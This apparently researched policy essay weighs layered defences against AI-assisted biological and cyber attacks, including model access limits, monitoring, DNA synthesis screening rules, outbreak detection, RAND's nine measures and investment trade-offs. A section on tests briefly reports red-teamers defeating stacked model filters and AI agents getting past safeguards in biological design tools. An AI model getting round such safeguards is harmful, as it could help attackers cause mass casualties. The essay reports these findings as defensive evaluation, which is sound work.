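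Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes a similar split. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This lets researchers with a good reason to ask difficult questions get answers without the company giving the same answers to everyone.

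Limiting access to approved users relies on the company choosing them well. If the FBI was right about the 2001 anthrax letters, the attacker was someone any such scheme would probably have approved. Limiting access also makes monitoring easier, because there are fewer users to monitor. A program that wrongly flags 1% of people would flag ten out of 1,000 approved users, compared with 10,000 out of a million, and someone could investigate each of those ten cases properly.

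Refusals, monitoring and access limits share a cause of failure. Each protects one company's model, so they all do much less good if an equally capable model is available without them. Google DeepMind says in its safety framework, quoted by Anterola and colleagues, that it expects its measures to work for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Anthropic calls safety a collective action problem. METR compared twelve companies' published safety policies in 2025 and found that nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and nine gave conditions for halting a model's deployment.

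### How much these safeguards would have to achieve

Anterola and colleagues measure one model's "exposure", though only for cybercrime. Exposure is the harm people do with the model under a given kind of access, relative to the harm they would do if anyone could use it over the internet. Public internet access therefore has an exposure of 1. Limited access gives a lower number, and releasing the model for anyone to download can give a higher one, since people can then copy it and remove its safeguards.

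One estimate is that safeguards for a model like Claude Mythos Preview would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under open public access. This is $1 billion, the damage at which California law counts a risk as catastrophic, divided by $68 billion, the estimated harm that public access would add in a year.

The $68 billion figure is much less solid than it looks, because the modellers assumed the success rates, attack volumes and exposure values behind it, which they describe as "author-calibrated priors for illustration". The comparison with the law is also loose, since the law is about damage from a single incident and the figure is a yearly total from many crimes.

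The target for exposure depends heavily on the model's estimate of what cybercrime costs the world, which is $500 billion a year with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the added harm is proportional to that cost, the target could be anywhere from about 7% at the low end of the interval to 0.7% at the high end. Help for defenders would also relax the target. If defensive AI prevents three-quarters of the harm from common crimes, $31 billion of harm remains, and the target would be a little over 3%.

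To meet any of these targets, a single safeguard would have to remove more than nine-tenths of the harm, and to meet the central figure it would have to remove 98.5%. Three safeguards that each let through a quarter of the harm would together let through about 1.6%, but only if they failed for unrelated reasons.

However, exposure depends on who has access as well as how many people do. A company that gives a model to 1% of its users might cut exposure by far more than 99% if it vets those users well, or by less if they are unusually skilled and a few of them are dangerous. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth. Anterola and colleagues offer no equivalent target for biology.

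### Screening of synthetic DNA

Biologists have ordered custom DNA from specialist companies for decades. A supplier that screens its orders checks whether the sequence is linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. This check happens at one physical step, obtaining genetic material, so it applies regardless of which AI model the customer consulted, or whether they used AI at all.

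Screening in the United States began as a voluntary practice and is now becoming a requirement. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which replaces a weaker framework from 2024. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its terms. People and institutions that receive federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Certified suppliers must screen orders with a program verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

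The policy takes effect in phases and will be in full force in October 2027. Anyone who violates it can lose federal funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution, which should give universities a reason to supervise purchases themselves. Flagged orders will also go directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so blocking an order can also alert them to the customer. In Lohn's learning model, a layer that blocks attackers without anyone noticing them eventually becomes less effective.

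A future administration could revise the policy, because it is an executive measure and not a law. In mid-November, bills on screening were pending in Congress, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law that covers every supplier and pass it early in the session that begins in January 2027.

Biosecurity experts mostly welcomed the policy. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a story in *Science*, 王 (2026) quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder.

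An EU-wide screening requirement was still only a proposal in June 2026, part of the European Biotech Act that the European Commission had presented in December 2025. Most of the regulation is about helping the industry grow, but the European Parliament's summary, *European Biotech Act*, lists preventing misuse among its objectives. The regulation would require screening and reporting for what BILL, a service that tracks legislation, calls biotechnology "products of concern". At present, member states' rules on such screening differ or don't exist.

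Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, must both approve the regulation. Health ministers first debated it on 16 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive and opens discussions*. At the same meeting they agreed their position on a companion directive covering genetically modified microbes and other matters. According to *GM microbes* (2026), by the campaign group Save Our Seeds, Parliament voted in November on rules for releasing such microbes, which is a separate issue from screening.

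The EESC (2026), a committee that advises the EU's institutions, recommends going further than the proposal by treating products of concern much like the chemicals used to make illegal drugs, with licences for users allowed to receive them. A licence would let the authorities check a customer once, in advance, instead of leaving each supplier to do it at every sale.

Before the new American policy appeared, Hopkins (2026) wrote in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that US requirements might lead suppliers around the world to adopt screening so they could keep selling to American customers. Hopkins thinks this incentive could substitute for an international agreement. Britain and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

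*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds work on screening. The nonprofit wants more than 80% of the companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030. It also wants 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests, and genetic material to remain cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers. The last goal matters for safety too, since researchers who find a safeguard tiresome will press for exceptions to it.

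### Detection and protection after release

Outbreak detection works whatever path the attacker took, like the shell around the reactor. It gives defenders more time, as a delaying layer does, but by letting them respond sooner rather than by slowing the attacker. If cases of a disease double every four days, noticing it 12 days earlier means responding to an eighth as many cases. The gain is lost if officials then take 12 days to decide what to do.

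Vaccines, treatments and well-prepared hospitals reduce deaths once an outbreak has begun. They are not tied to any one step in the chain, and they work against natural outbreaks as well as deliberate ones. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that DNA screening was necessary but only one tool among many, and that vaccine research and hospital preparedness needed more resources.

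The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026) treats the COVID-19 pandemic as a stress test of existing disease monitoring systems. Natural outbreaks show how well these systems work, which is an advantage over safeguards that only an attacker would set off, since those can go untested for years. The report also covers attribution, which means establishing who was responsible for an attack. Attribution comes too late to protect anyone from the first attack, but the prospect of being identified may discourage people from attempting one, and an arrest can prevent a second.

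### RAND's nine measures

In January 2026, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues at RAND collected safeguards from many sources in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*. The measures ranged from filters on AI models to controls on supplies and monitoring for disease. In August, a RAND team led by Steph Guerra published a strategy that proposed nine measures as a defence in depth against biological attacks that use AI.

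Axios summarises the nine safeguards as having four aims: managing access to dangerous information, disrupting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse, and deterring people from trying. Guerra described them as a "layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches".

The reinforcement is easiest to see in detection. The monitoring program in the earlier example flagged one attacker and 10,000 innocent people. Suppose a DNA supplier's checks also flag every attacker and 1% of everyone else, for unrelated reasons. If the two organisations compared their lists, about 100 innocent people would be on both. A third independent check of the same quality would leave the attacker and about one innocent person. Combining three mediocre warnings can therefore produce a very good one. Sentinel Bio is looking to develop ways of passing such signals to law enforcement, which it considers an increasingly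 important complement to refusals and access limits.

Real warnings would overlap more than this, since a vaccine researcher might look suspicious to all three organisations for the same innocent reason. Sharing customer lists would also reduce customers' privacy. The method would be weaker against shorter chains. If an attack no longer involves one of the three activities, investigators would again have 100 innocent suspects for every attacker.

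The nine measures cover actors from individuals working alone to groups with government support, but they do not amount to nine layers against each one. A refusal may be enough to stop someone with no training, but it means little to a state laboratory, which may be more concerned about attribution. The number of layers that matter against any one attacker could be much smaller than nine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a similar gap at a company that paid for four layers and had one.

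RAND also counts preparedness for an outbreak as a deterrent, since an attacker who expects vaccines and hospitals to limit the damage has less reason to try. This fits Righetti's assumption that people are more willing to attempt something they expect to work. It fits Aum Shinrikyo less well, because repeated failure did not deter the cult. Preparedness will probably do more to deter attackers who want a particular result than to deter people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

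Some of the measures hinder scientific research. RAND recommends protecting certain biological tools and data that researchers also use to develop medicines. Much of this material is public because biologists share data to make discoveries and save lives. Guerra proposes large new projects to produce the data that medicine needs, with tiered access so that legitimate scientists could still use the data most open to misuse. Guerra also says AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, which would leave some time to build such a system.

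### Tests of real layers

Researchers have tested a few of these layers, with mixed results. In 2025 the research group FAR.AI found that a stack of filters that had stopped ordinary attacks failed when the group attacked the filters as a set. Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* that safeguards built into biological design tools were ineffective against the AI agents of the time.

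Both results are good reasons not to multiply the layers' separate failure rates together. They are weaker evidence about how many real attackers would get through, because the testers are experts with time and a legal right to keep trying, and nobody reports them to the police. In the terms of the earlier models, the tests measure whether a layer blocks an attack but leave out detection.

It is harder to show that a safeguard works than to show that it can fail. By the 3/n rule of thumb, testers would need about 200 varied and realistic tests without a failure to be fairly sure that a safeguard lets through at most 1.5% of attempts. The result would also go out of date as attackers got better tools. NIST's plan to test suppliers and their screening programs is a start, since the United States has so far relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves.

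Experts have estimated how much model safeguards and screening would achieve together, but no test has followed an attempt through all the layers, from the model to the hospital. Such a test seems hard to run, except by testing neighbouring layers in pairs and holding exercises for the rest.

### Where to invest

Almost no one wants to rely on a single layer, but money and political attention are limited, and people disagree about which layer should get more of them. A worked example suggests why this disagreement is hard to settle by calculation.

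Suppose technology cuts the earlier six-step chain to two steps, raising successes from about 0.7 to 90 per 1,000 attempts. A safeguard on the model that keeps all six steps in place for nine out of ten attackers would reduce successes to about 10. A check on materials that stops nine out of ten attackers at one of the two remaining steps would reduce them to nine. Preparations that cut the harm from each success by nine-tenths would still leave 90 successes, but their total harm would equal that of nine successes without the preparations. Any two of these measures together would leave about a tenth of the harm that one alone would, if they failed for unrelated reasons.

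On those numbers, they are almost equally good. The dispute is over which of them could achieve a 90% cut, what it would cost, and how long it would last.

The case for investing in safeguards on the model is that only they can keep the chain from getting shorter. A few companies make the most capable models, and each can change a safeguard for all its users at once. The same safeguards can cover both biology and cybercrime, whereas suppliers can't stop a network intruder, who needs no material that they could screen. But safeguards on a model work only until someone releases an equally capable model without them. Downloadable models have trailed the best ones by only months in AISI's cyber tests, so these safeguards may delay misuse rather than prevent it.

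Safeguards on physical supply merit attention because AI can provide information but not materials. If AI makes the knowledge steps easy, most of the remaining obstacles are physical, and a safeguard there works regardless of which model someone uses. A good check on materials also prevents more successes when the chain has fewer other steps. In the example, it prevents 81 successes per 1,000 attempts at the two-step chain, compared with fewer than one per 1,000 at the six-step chain.

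A safeguard prevents no attacks if attackers no longer need the step it protects. Sentinel Bio, which has long championed screening measures, accepts that screening may one day prove less robust than it had hoped, and would then give those measures less priority. It is already starting a programme on other parts of the physical supply chain, and is optimistic about combining signals of misuse from several of them. Investing in safeguards across the physical supply chain is less risky than investing in any single check.

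Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do. Calling resilience the most neglected defence is a claim about where the next dollar would do the most good, so someone can accept it and still think that safeguards on models matter more overall.

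Resilience is also the easiest of the three to justify when nobody knows which steps technology will remove, because it doesn't depend on any of them. On Righetti's figures, halving the deaths from each attack would prevent about 1,000 expected deaths a year at the start, and more than 50,000 if AI both made many more people capable of an attack and made more of them try. Even if the sceptics are right and AI adds very little risk, better hospitals and faster detection would save lives in natural outbreaks. Defenders can also use AI for this work. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) urges the United States to invest in AI for disease surveillance, diagnosis and treatment.

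There are two serious objections to relying on resilience. First, it doesn't prevent attacks, so some people die even when it works. Second, if successful attacks become ten times as common, defenders have to cut the harm from each one tenfold to keep the total harm the same. Even a tenfold cut might leave an unbearable number of deaths from a weapon that could kill billions in one use.

The Belfer Center argues that security and innovation need not compete, since the infrastructure behind American biotechnology and AI also supports defence against disease. This is more convincing for resilience than for refusals and screening, because those sometimes get in the way of research and a vaccine programme doesn't. The Belfer Center also acknowledges that regulation often has compliance costs.

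The layers also take different amounts of time to build. An AI company can restrict a model on the day of its release, the American screening policy will not be in full force until October 2027, and new vaccines and hospital capacity usually take years. A model safeguard that holds for only a year delays the danger by a year, and that delay can be very valuable if governments use it to build the slower layers.
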